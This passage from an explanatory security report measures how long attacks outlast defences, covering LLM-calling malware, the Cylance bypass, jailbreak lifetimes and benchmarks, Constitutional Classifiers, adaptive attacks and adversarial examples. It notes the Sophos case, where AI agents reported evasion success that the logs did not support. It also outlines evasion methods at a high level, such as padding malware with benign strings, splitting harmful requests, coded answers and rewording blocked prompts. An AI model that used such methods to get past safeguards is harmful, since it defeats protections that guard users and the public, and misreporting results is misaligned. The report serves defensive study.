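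For some attacks, the file-level lag no longer means much. Investigators at the security company Huntress recovered and rebuilt the one-off AI-written script that SC Media described. A signature based on their copy would have a release date, but it would probably have no further attacks to stop. The script listed an organisation's users and computers, which is old behaviour, so detection for that behaviour may well have existed before the script did.

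### The promise of machine learning, and the Cylance bypass

Machine-learning antivirus was supposed to remove the delay. Its makers train a model on millions of harmless and malicious files, using features such as a program's structure and the text inside it. The model scores a new file by how closely it resembles each group. Since it needs no stored pattern for that file, it can in principle block malware that nobody has reported, which would make the lag negative.

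Cylance, a US company, built its business on this promise. In a 2018 test that Cylance commissioned, the British laboratory SE Labs ran a Cylance model from May 2015 against well-known later malware and found that the model could stop threats that appeared, on average, about two years after Cylance had trained it. But the attackers behind that malware had no particular reason to design it to evade Cylance's model.

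On 18 July 2019, researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber published a test with malware that did take the model into account. They had found that the model strongly favoured files resembling a certain video game. When they added text from the game to malicious files, the product accepted most of them, though the files did the same harm as before. The method, which Skylight called a universal bypass, worked on all ten programs on a list of that May's most common malware and on more than four fifths of a larger set of 384.

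Cylance, by then part of BlackBerry, replied on 21 July. It disputed the word "universal" on the grounds that the method defeated only one of the product's protective components, and only in some circumstances. It said it had already corrected the scoring on its own servers and would send new software to customers' computers over the next few days. The lag from publication to fix was therefore at most three days for the servers and somewhat longer for the computers. It would be more than a year if measured from the academic papers that described similar attacks on malware models in 2018.

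The company said it had added checks for tampering with the features that the model reads, made the model less sensitive to any one group of features, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. These changes go further than blocking text from one game. However, the announcement gave no results for other kinds of added material, so three days is the lag to a first fix, and the date when the defence covered those other kinds remains unknown. The changes also did not protect other companies' models, which might have had similar biases.

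The EMBER2024 files provide a more recent test of such models. Joyce and colleagues trained a standard model on the first 52 weeks of files and tested it on the next 12. Given one malicious and one harmless file at random, the model rated the malicious one as more suspicious 99.7% of the time. For the 6,315 malicious files that every engine had initially missed, the figure fell to 95.4%, which means the share of wrong rankings was about fifteen times as high. Such errors need to be very rare in a product that scans thousands of harmless files for each malicious one.

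The model also did worse on 75 malware families that were absent from its training data. On a score that combines how much malware a model finds with how often its alarms are correct, it got 0.90 for the new families and over 0.99 for the full test set. Part of the drop occurred because malicious files made up half of the full test set but less than 1% of the one for new families, and alarms are less often correct when malware is rare. The model scored only 0.57 on the initially undetected files, even though there were more than twice as many of them as files from new families, so they were harder to detect.

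Machine learning seems to have removed much of the delay for new versions of familiar malware. The delay remains for files that differ from the training data, either because they belong to a new family or because someone altered them until the model classified them as harmless. A model trained a year before a new version of familiar malware appears can detect it, which is a lag of minus one year, and still need an urgent repair to detect files unlike its training data.

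### Malware that calls a language model

In 2025, security companies began publishing examples of malware that requests commands or code from a language model while it runs. The worry was that the responses could differ on each computer, leaving nothing stable for a signature to match. Few cases are known, and their dates need to be interpreted carefully.

LAMEHUG is the earliest such program known from a real attack. Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, learned on 10 July 2025 of emails carrying it to government bodies, and published a warning on 17 July. Google, which calls it PROMPTSTEAL, says it discovered the program in June. The program used a language model to generate commands for collecting information about the infected computer and copying documents.

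In September 2025 the security company SentinelOne presented an older program, MalTerminal, which could ask an OpenAI model to write either ransomware or code for controlling a machine remotely. MalTerminal used an API endpoint that OpenAI retired in early November 2023, so its author had probably written it before then. The endpoint is better evidence of its age than the date inside the file, which the author could have set to anything. If so, at least 22 months passed between the program's creation and the first public report, but SentinelOne found no sign that anyone had used it in an attack.

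The quick response to PromptLock can be misread. On 26 August 2025 the antivirus company ESET announced what it called the first AI-powered ransomware, based on samples that had reached VirusTotal a day earlier, and it already had a detection name for it. The samples turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, who had uploaded them while testing. The lag for those files was about one day, but it is counted from when the researchers uploaded them to a service that antivirus companies monitor, which a criminal would have been unlikely to do.

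Google found the malware PROMPTFLUX in early June 2025 and described it on 5 November. It prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's own code so that antivirus products would not recognise it. Google judged that PROMPTFLUX was still under development and could not yet break into a computer. It disabled the accounts and other resources behind the malware.

In February 2026, Google described HONESTCUE, a program that requested code from Gemini and ran it in memory without saving it as a file. Google had seen samples in September 2025. ESET also reported PROMPTSPY, an Android program, in February 2026.

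| Program | Earliest known date | First public report | First detection by a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalTerminal | Probably before November 2023 | September 2025 | Undated |
| LAMEHUG | June 2025 | 17 July 2025 | Undated |
| PROMPTFLUX | June 2025 | 5 November 2025 | Undated |
| PromptLock | 25 August 2025 | 26 August 2025 | By 26 August 2025 |
| HONESTCUE | September 2025 | February 2026 | Undated |
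| PROMPTSPY | Early 2026 | February 2026 | By February 2026 |

The last column is mostly empty because analysts found these programs by investigating incidents or searching archives, and an analyst's discovery of a program doesn't show that a product would have stopped it. The dates for PromptLock and PROMPTSPY mark protection against known samples only, so they don't show when defences covered the technique itself.

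It is hard to tell whether existing behavioural detection already caught these programs. PromptLock and, as far as anyone knows, MalTerminal had no victims, and PROMPTFLUX was unfinished, so they offered no real test. LAMEHUG did have targets. It collected system information and copied documents, which endpoint software has long watched for, but the public accounts don't establish whether that software raised an alarm on the victims' machines. HONESTCUE leaves less for a file scanner to examine, though the code still has to act on the computer once it runs. The best direct evidence remains McBroom's small study, in which behavioural tools caught all 12 samples from customers' computers.

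Unlike ordinary malware, a program that relies on a commercial model needs an account or access key, which the model's provider can cancel. SentinelOne found MalTerminal by searching files for such keys and for instructions to models. When a provider cancels a key, every copy that depends on it loses access to the model at once, without victims having to install anything. Cancelling keys works less well against CLOSEDQUORUM, which uses several commercial models, because more than one provider may have to act. It fails against malware that includes its own model or uses one on the attacker's server.

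The cases are also a small part of what security companies handle. Sophos, a British company, reviewed a year of its own investigations up to 29 June 2026 and found 86 that its staff had tagged as involving AI. It confirmed that attackers had used AI in 34 of them. A lag calculated from unchecked tags would therefore include many cases with no confirmed use of AI by attackers.

By November 2026, reports increasingly covered agentic frameworks such as ARTEX, which run an attack from outside the victim's computer. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers were using multi-agent frameworks to speed up intrusions. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), written for Palo Alto Networks, tracks campaigns in which the agents used standard tools and left distinct traces. This is mildly encouraging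 for defenders, since a product that recognises the tools doesn't need to identify what is directing them.

### Testing malware against the products

Attackers can also use AI before an attack to find out whether a product will stop their malware. Sophos uncovered the best-documented case, which Help Net Security covered on 2 June 2026 in *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (EDR stands for endpoint detection and response). According to Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, an attacker used AI agents to help build malware and test it repeatedly against endpoint products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. The work produced nearly 80 modules that tried more than 70 techniques.

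The agents first reported a high failure rate and, after several rounds, almost universal success. Sophos warns that the test records don't necessarily support this, and could not explain the discrepancy, so the claimed success rate can't be used to estimate how many attacks the products would miss. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Uses AI to Build EDR Evasion Tools* also notes that a human reviewed the results at each turn and that the malware itself contained no AI.

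The attacker's own testing exposed the operation when a test machine appeared among the computers of a Sophos customer and set off alerts for malicious files in a test folder. At least some of the malware was therefore detectable while it was still under development. This isn't enough to establish a negative lag for the whole project, because Sophos links the work to known ransomware and data-theft operations and doesn't say when the tools first reached a victim. Its report lists the protections that apply but not their release dates.

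Even if the reported success was exaggerated, attackers' repeated testing makes the lag harder to measure. Suppose a product has a 90% chance of catching each new variant, independently of the others. An attacker who makes a single variant has a 10% chance of getting past it. With ten variants, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The true figure would usually be lower because real variants resemble each other. Even so, an attacker who tests in private can discard the failures and use only the variant that worked.

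A product's average detection rate is then a poor guide to its performance on the first day of such an attack. The files that reach victims have already evaded the product in the attacker's tests, so their lag is positive from the start. It ends when the vendor obtains one of the files, or when the product detects something that did not show up on the attacker's test machines. To measure this lag, a tester would need variants refined against the product, such as those Skylight refined against Cylance's, and would have to report their lag separately from that of ordinary malware.

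## Measuring the lag for jailbreaks

A jailbreak is usually a piece of text, so anyone can copy, reword or translate it. Suppose a researcher publishes a new jailbreak technique on 1 March. A chatbot starts refusing the published prompt on 4 March, but the last of five simple rewordings works until 10 April. On 20 May the technique enters the test suites that developers run on new models. The lag is 3 days if measured to the first blocked prompt, 40 days to coverage of the technique and 80 days to its inclusion in the test suites.

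For misuse, the 40-day figure matters most, as it did for malware. The test-suite date matters too because developers often replace their models. Until the suites include a technique, a developer can release a new model that is vulnerable to it without noticing. The suites may also include a technique before any developer has managed to block it.

### How long the jailbreaks of 2023 lasted

Jailbreaks from ChatGPT's first year are unusually well documented because users shared them openly. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had posted on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. It sorted them by wording into 131 families. Most families were small, and on average two accounts shared them over 42 days. The larger families averaged 24 accounts and 208 days, perhaps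 because users pass on and modify the prompts that work.

The study's best-known figure is that one highly effective prompt stayed online for more than 240 days. This measures how long the prompt circulated, which may differ from how long it worked. A prompt can stay online after the developer has blocked it, and it can work for months before it reaches a public page. For example, the members of one Discord group asked each other not to post their prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Their family of prompts took 109 days to reach the prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit.

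To find out what still worked, Shen and colleagues tried 55 prompts from the 11 largest families on three date-stamped versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They combined each prompt with 390 questions that OpenAI's rules forbade and counted how often the model answered.

| Version of GPT-3.5 (2023) | Question alone | Average jailbreak prompt | Best jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
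| 13 June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| 6 November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The first column is high because the forbidden topics included political lobbying and financial advice, which the model often discussed anyway. For illegal activity, the March version answered 5% of the plain questions and 52% of those with a jailbreak prompt.

OpenAI began blocking most of these prompts in a version released after 13 June and no later than 6 November. The oldest large family first appeared on 8 January. If its first prompt still worked in June, as most did, the lag before OpenAI blocked it was between 156 and 302 days. The range is wide because the researchers tested no version between the June and November ones.

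But the November version didn't cover the technique. It refused even to add 1 and 1 when the sum came with one of the blocked prompts, which suggests that the new safeguard reacted to the prompt's wording and ignored the question. This would also explain why the average jailbreak prompt did worse in November than no jailbreak at all. Light automatic rewording raised the average success rate from 10.3% to as much as 38.8%, and the best prompt's rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. Rewording usually beat the original prompt in fewer than ten attempts. The 302 days are therefore an upper limit for blocking a prompt, and the lag to coverage hadn't ended when the study did. GPT-3.5 is now obsolete, so neither lag describes current chatbots.

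### Deciding whether a jailbreak worked

The end date of the lag also depends on what the tester accepts as a successful jailbreak. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight known attacks on three open-weight models and scored the responses in several ways. One attack translated harmful requests into little-used languages. Its success rate was 96.0% under a check that only looked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a language model judged whether the response was specific and convincing. On one of the three models, 31 of 50 responses only translated the request back into English. A tester using the first check would therefore record a long lag for an attack that rarely produced anything harmful.

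The number of attempts matters too, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A jailbreak that works once in a hundred tries will almost certainly fail a single test and appear to be blocked, yet it has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 independent tries (1 − 0.99^90). Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2, an older model from Meta, 50 harmful questions without any jailbreak. The stricter judge found no harmful answers when they asked each question once, but at least one for half of the questions when they asked each 100 times. Some of the responses were incoherent, so the true share may be lower. A report that a jailbreak was "blocked on 4 March" therefore means little unless the tester reports how many times the prompt failed.

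### Old techniques on newer models

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a more careful judge and used it to compare models of different ages. Their system removes the padding that jailbreaks tend to produce, such as role-play and disclaimers, and checks whether the rest fully answers the original question. It agreed with human reviewers on 97% of 330 difficult cases. On the same cases, the judging method from Shen and colleagues' study, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, missed every real success. Success rates from separate studies therefore can't be joined into one timeline. The fall that Shen and colleagues measured is more reliable than a comparison across studies because they used the same method for all three versions.

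Huang and colleagues used their new judge to re-run 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 models in order of release, four from Meta's Llama series and eight from OpenAI's GPT series. Success rates were generally lower for newer models, most clearly within a series. Developers seem to deal with published techniques eventually, at least in the form the researchers reproduced.

Huang and colleagues used an old form of the jailbreaks, prepared with the help of Llama 2 or GPT-4o-mini. They didn't adapt the jailbreaks to the newer models, although an attacker would. The trend also can't be used to predict how a new model will respond to a technique invented after its release, so a model that resists all 11 methods may still fail against another. A low success rate may not reflect a defence, because some smaller models failed to follow the more complicated jailbreaks and produced nothing useful.

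The results also can't show the lag in days, because releases are months apart and a developer may have blocked a technique in an existing model between two releases.

### Getting a technique into the test suites

Before a developer can test a model against a published jailbreak, somebody has to turn the paper into working code and check that the code performs as the paper reported. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng et al., 2026) says that engineers do this by hand and that attacks reach the shared test suites weeks or months after publication, but it gives no measurements of that delay. In the paper's own system, one AI agent plans the code, another writes it and a third checks it against the plan. The system took an average of 28.2 minutes per attack across 30 attacks, and 82% of the runs finished within an hour.

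Dividing the weeks or months by 28.2 minutes would not give a valid speed-up, because the 28.2 minutes are working time, while the weeks or months include the time a paper waits for someone to pick it up. The 30 attacks date from October 2023 to December 2025, so the system was working through a backlog. Fang and colleagues leave the automatic collection of new papers for future work, so for now a person still has to notice a paper and start the process.

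The copies were fairly accurate. Their success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but there were errors in both directions. The typical gap was 5.7 points, and the worst copy fell 16 points short. A weak copy in a test suite makes models look safer than they are. In a trial with five of the attacks, the average success rate was 86.3% when the agents could read the original code and 66.5% when they had only the paper.

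Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models. The average success rate was 78.8% against GPT-3.5 and 29.5% against the much newer GPT-5.1, which fits the downward trend in *JailMeter*. Success rates against GPT-5.1 ranged from 0% for six attacks to 94% for one. Another attack succeeded 78% of the time, even though its inventors had published it in October 2024, the year before OpenAI released GPT-5.1. The lag to coverage had therefore not ended for that technique and that model. An open-weight OpenAI model had the lowest average, 9.1%, but one attack still succeeded against it 82% of the time.

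A developer learns from a quick test that a defence is missing. Staff then have to build one, check that it doesn't block harmless requests, and release it. In the example at the start of this section, the developer covered the technique on 10 April, almost six weeks before it entered the test suites. Adding it to the suites on 1 March would have made no difference unless the developer had worked faster because of the early result. Earlier testing helps most when the developer doesn't know that its model is vulnerable.

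Adding an attack to the suite early can also be misleading if the developer trains its defence on the suite's copy of that attack. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that a system which turns papers into working attacks could help people who want to misuse those attacks.

### Retraining a filter from one example

Once a developer knows about a jailbreak, it can retrain the main model, the safeguard classifier, or both. Retraining the main model is slower and may change how it answers other users. Retraining the classifier avoids this, but Sangfor's automated system needs at least 30 examples of a new jailbreak. *Rapid Response* tests whether a developer could manage with a single example.

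The method works like this:

1. The developer confirms that a jailbreak has worked. The researchers assume that this happens after the user has received the answer, because a thorough check may be too slow or expensive to run during the conversation.
2. A language model summarises the technique and writes new prompts in the same style about other harmful subjects. The researchers had it make 1,000 attempts per technique.
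3. The developer mixes these prompts with harmless questions from real users, which teach the classifier what to let through.
4. The developer retrains the classifier that screens incoming prompts.
5. The developer adjusts the classifier's threshold, the score above which it blocks a prompt, to keep the refusal rate for harmless questions where it was.
6. The developer tries the new classifier on fresh prompts that use the technique, on variants that it has not seen, and on more harmless questions.

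The researchers tested this with six jailbreak techniques and three language models. After one example of each technique, the success rate fell by 99.6% for new prompts using the same techniques and by 93.6% for unseen variants. The generated prompts accounted for much of the improvement. Without them, the average success rate across both kinds of attack was 12%, compared with about 1.3% when the classifier had the full set. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless questions than before.

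The researchers also tried a cheaper defence, in which a language model writes text patterns for the system to block. It cut the success rate of the original techniques more than fifteenfold after one example but did considerably worse on the variants, a weakness it shares with malware signatures. A developer who tested only the original prompts might choose this method and record a short lag, even though it doesn't reliably block variants of the technique.

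The classifier's result on unseen variants is more useful because it comes closer to measuring coverage. But the researchers chose the variants beforehand. One variant, for example, hid requests in a different code from the one used in the original technique. A real attacker could probe the retrained classifier until something got through, and the researchers warn that attackers who know about the method may design jailbreaks to exploit it.

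They also measured speed by the number of examples, not in hours. Like Sangfor's cycle time, their result excludes the time it takes to find the first successful jailbreak.

### The cost of a stronger classifier

A classifier protects users' conversations only if it is practical for the developer to keep it switched on, as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow and what to block. They mainly guard against universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work for most of the harmful questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

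The 2025 design used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this design required 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic. The company's testers later found two ways past it. One was to scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless text. The other was to get the model to answer in coded language, which looked harmless when the classifier checked the answer without the prompt.

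Anthropic's researchers responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool than the older pair of classifiers but used 50% more compute. They then put a classifier that needed less compute in front of it, so that only suspicious conversations reached the exchange classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a small calculation on numbers that the main model already produces while writing its answer. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic on to the second classifier.

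| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious failures found | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

A serious failure is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The rebuilt 2025 design had different settings from the original, so its refusal rate differs from the 0.38% reported earlier.

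The cost saving is large and fairly certain. The gain in protection is less certain because the testers found so few failures. At the failure rate of the rebuilt 2025 design, 198,000 prompts would have produced three to four serious failures on average. If failures were independent, chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time.

The testers found four jailbreaks that answered all eight questions against the rebuilt 2025 design, after an average of 27 hours each by their own estimate. They found none against the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts from outside the testing programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier design, with considerable effort and automated tools. Nobody in the programme had managed that, so the failure to find any against the final version may partly reflect who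 was testing it.

A successful jailbreak can make the model perform worse. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that used the new methods. The researchers don't rely on this drop for protection, since attackers can probably find jailbreaks that reduce performance less.

The lag for the two weaknesses in the 2025 design is unknown because Cunningham and colleagues don't say when the testers found them. The final version ran on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system monitors requests without acting on them. Those dates therefore don't mark the start of protection. The 2025 design's computing needs and refusals limited where Anthropic could use it. If a defence is too expensive to run in a product, the lag for that product continues after the defence is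 invented.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how long its own experts need to get past a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes a 40-fold difference in the effort needed for two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* specifies that this figure refers to finding a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads the team that does this work, gives the times for such a comparison, which rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. The institute's experts eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

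The improvement is uneven. Jailbreaking took 5 hours for requests related to biological weapons and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. More capable models were hardly more resistant, with capability accounting for only about 10% of the variation. Davies attributes the gains to developers' work on safeguards, so a developer that protects against harmful requests on one subject may have done little to protect against others.

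In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies's team had got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The earlier 7-hour result involved a different subject and possibly another developer's model, so the shorter time isn't evidence that safeguards have weakened.

None of these times is a lag. They measure how long an attacker has to search, whereas the lag measures how long the attacker can use what the search turns up. A simple model connects the two. Suppose an attacker works for *T* hours to find a jailbreak, uses it for *L* hours until the developer blocks it, and then starts searching again:

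share of time with a working jailbreak = L / (L + T)

| Time until the developer blocks it | Search takes 10 minutes | Search takes 7 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 99.95% | 98% |
| 7 hours | 98% | 50% |

Making the search for a jailbreak 40 times longer hardly reduces a persistent expert's access if the developer takes two weeks to block each jailbreak, but cuts it by about half if the developer takes seven hours. Harder safeguards and faster repairs therefore work much better together than separately.

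The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. Most people who want to misuse a chatbot are less skilled than the institute's experts, so their searches would take longer. But they can copy a jailbreak someone else has found, and several attackers can search at once. The developer can also close an attacker's account, which ends their access without blocking the technique.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

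Most of the defences described so far were tested against attacks prepared in advance. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests reveal very little. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each of 12 published defences. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

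Only two of these defences were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. RPO adds protective text to the prompt, and the adapted attacks beat it 96% to 98% of the time. Circuit Breakers changes the model through training, and the attacks beat it every time. *Rapid Response* had already noted that people publicly broke it within hours of its release. The other ten defences dealt with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads for a user. Four were separate filters, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth.

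People were even better at this than the automated methods. More than 500 took part in an online contest, and in a set of cases that both tried, the contestants between them beat the defence every time, compared with 69% for an automated search. Nasr and colleagues also found that combining several filters did not solve the problem. (The difficulty is much older than chatbots, as the next section explains.)

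This is a serious objection to many published end dates. If a developer tests a fixed set of prompts and then announces that it has blocked a technique, the date applies only to those prompts. A skilled attacker may have the technique working again the same day. Shen and colleagues found that light rewording made prompts that OpenAI had blocked work again.

Developers can reply that a defence may be worth having even if somebody can break it. Cunningham and colleagues accept that no defence is perfectly robust, and they measure how much work it takes to defeat theirs. Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not measure this. They gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could fail, and they did not test Constitutional Classifiers. Their results are therefore compatible with the UK institute's finding that experts always succeeded but needed hours, rather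 than the earlier minutes, for some models.

How much protection those hours give depends on the attacker. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters can stop unsophisticated attacks, and many casual users will give up long before the seventh hour, but a well-funded group can easily spend a day on an attack. The reply is therefore convincing for misuse that needs continued access to the model, but much weaker when a few answers are enough to do the damage.

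A tester can allow for the objection by also measuring how many hours a skilled attacker who knows about the new defence needs to get the technique working again. The attacker starts after the developer has blocked the original prompt and the prepared variants, and the tester reports the hours next to the lag. If the block took 14 days to build and the attacker gets around it in 7 hours, the 14-day lag applies only to people who keep using the old prompts.

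## Measuring the lag for adversarial examples

The technique of fooling an image-recognition model with tiny, calculated changes to a picture has been public since December 2013, and no general defence against it has reached products. An analyst therefore can't yet calculate the full lag, but can measure how long it has lasted so far and how well the partial defences work.

### The attack of 2013

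Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a neural network classified correctly and calculated very small pixel changes that would make it misclassify them. They succeeded with every picture they tried, on all the networks they studied. One network labelled a whole set of altered pictures as ostriches, although they looked unchanged to a person. Random noise is much less effective: a network still recognised about half of a set of handwritten digits under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but it recognised none of the digits that the researchers had altered specifically for it.

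Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. An attacker can therefore alter a picture to fool their own model, then use it against one whose internals are secret.

December 2013 is a reasonable start date for small input changes that fool deep networks, which are the attacks most defences address. The start date could arguably be earlier, since *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the field back to work from 2004 on getting spam past filters.

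### Training against the attack

Szegedy and colleagues already suggested adding adversarial examples to the training data. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described a fast way to generate them for this purpose. But this method takes a single step, and later tests showed that networks trained on its output could still fail completely against an attack that takes many small steps.

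In June 2017, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the form of adversarial training that most later work builds on. They began by stating exactly what a robust model should achieve:

minimise over θ: E [ maximise over δ in S: L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

- x is an image and y is its correct label.
- θ (theta) stands for the model's weights.
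- δ (delta) is the change that the attacker makes to the image.
- S is the set of changes that the attacker may choose from.
- L is the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse.
- E is the average over all the images the model might receive.

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the permitted change that does the most harm, and in the outer part, the developer looks for weights that keep the average harm from those changes low. Training alternates between the two. For each batch of images, the computer calculates the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss fastest, and uses it to alter the images in several small steps. It then adjusts the weights so that the model does better on the altered images.

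The guarantee covers only the changes in the set S. In the main tests on colour pictures, each colour value could change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%. A sticker on a stop sign changes a few pixels by far more than that, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

The network that Mądry and colleagues used for colour pictures got 87.3% of ordinary images right after adversarial training, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Under their strongest attack, the adversarially trained network got 45.8% right. Adversarial training also took about eight times as much computation, because they used seven attack steps for every adjustment of the weights, and each step takes roughly as much calculation as the adjustment itself. The network also had to be large, because small ones trained this way sometimes learned nothing useful and gave every image the same label.

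### Defences that looked finished

Other researchers proposed defences that needed less computation, and many reported better results. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading conference. Seven of them worked by making the gradient hard to use, for example by adding a processing step with no usable gradient or by randomly changing the image before it reaches the model. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail, so the model appears robust in tests. But changes to the image that fool the model still exist, and an attacker can find them by using a smooth approximation of the processing step or by averaging over the randomness.

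Athalye and colleagues got past six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of them. The two defences that did not rely on spoiled gradients both used adversarial training, and the one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy. The re-test came out in February 2018, before the conference took place. Anyone who had recorded those seven papers as the end of the lag would have had to revise the measurement within months.

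The obvious remedy was for inventors to test each defence with attacks adapted to it. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 recent defences from three leading conferences and got past all of them. Many inventors had tested their defences with attacks that had beaten earlier ones, without adapting the attacks. The inventors of 12 defences accepted the results, and those of the 13th did not reply.

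Tramèr and colleagues picked the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't prove that every defence of the period was worthless. But they reported every defence they picked. Some of the defences combined a new method with adversarial training, and many of these combinations were weaker than adversarial training alone.

An inventor's own test is therefore poor evidence for an end date, even when it includes an adaptive attack. The date should stay provisional until somebody else has made a serious attempt to break the defence. (The jailbreak defences that failed against adaptive attacks in 2025 repeated this history.)

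### The best score so far

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that began in 2020, runs a standard test on defences. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that this test combines four attack methods. RobustBench lowers a defence's score if an attack adapted to it does more damage. The best-known RobustBench table uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour pictures in ten classes such as cats and lorries, and allows the same change of 8 out of 255. The table below lists the best score at several dates.

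| Published | Correct under attack | Correct on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no defence | 0% | 94.78% |
| 2018 (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| October 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| March 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

This is real progress, but the best model still gets more than one attacked picture in four wrong, even under a limit that real attackers don't have to follow. The task is also easy. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best score on RobustBench is 42.66%.

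The 2024 model is only about one point behind the undefended one in ordinary accuracy, so the loss from defending a model seems to have nearly vanished. However, the 2024 model is a much larger network, and its developers trained it with 300 million extra computer-generated pictures, about 6,000 times the number in the CIFAR-10 training set. An undefended network of that size might do better than 94.78%. *VanillaBench* makes a fairer comparison by pairing each robust model with an ordinary one of the same design.

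Adapted attacks still change the rankings. A method from June 2024 scored 75.28% on the standard test, which would have been the record, but an adapted attack cut its score to 73.10%. Another entry's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20%.

The 2024 record still ranked first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), and none of the 98 models that *VanillaBench* took from the table was newer than 2024. The method may have reached its limit, or researchers may have stopped competing. Rando and colleagues report that the field has moved on to language models, so two years without a new record are weak evidence of a limit.

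### Why companies were in no hurry

Organisations will adopt a defence with these drawbacks only if they want it. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations about how they protected their machine-learning systems. According to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), most of the machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to protect them. *Ares* (2022) reports that most organisations in an industry survey, apparently the same one, had heard of adversarial examples but lacked tools to study or reduce the threat. One comment was that the subject "looks futuristic".

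The sample was small and left out start-ups. But 22 of the 28 organisations worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, health care and government, so organisations in less sensitive fields were probably no better prepared. Only two of the 28 built their systems from scratch, and ten relied on machine-learning services from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Many of the organisations would have had to wait for a supplier to provide a defence, as antivirus customers do.

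Later surveys suggest that awareness remained low. *Comparative Insights* cites interviews by Boenisch and colleagues with 72 participants, which found that practitioners put working features ahead of security. When Kathrin Grosse presented a large survey of practitioners at a research seminar in July 2022, several people from industry remarked that real attackers guess. The exchange prompted Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues to look for evidence, which they discuss in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023).

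The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning model detects phishing pages, the fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022, the model had classified about 9,000 pages with low confidence. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers closely examined 100 evasive pages and found tricks that attackers had known for decades.

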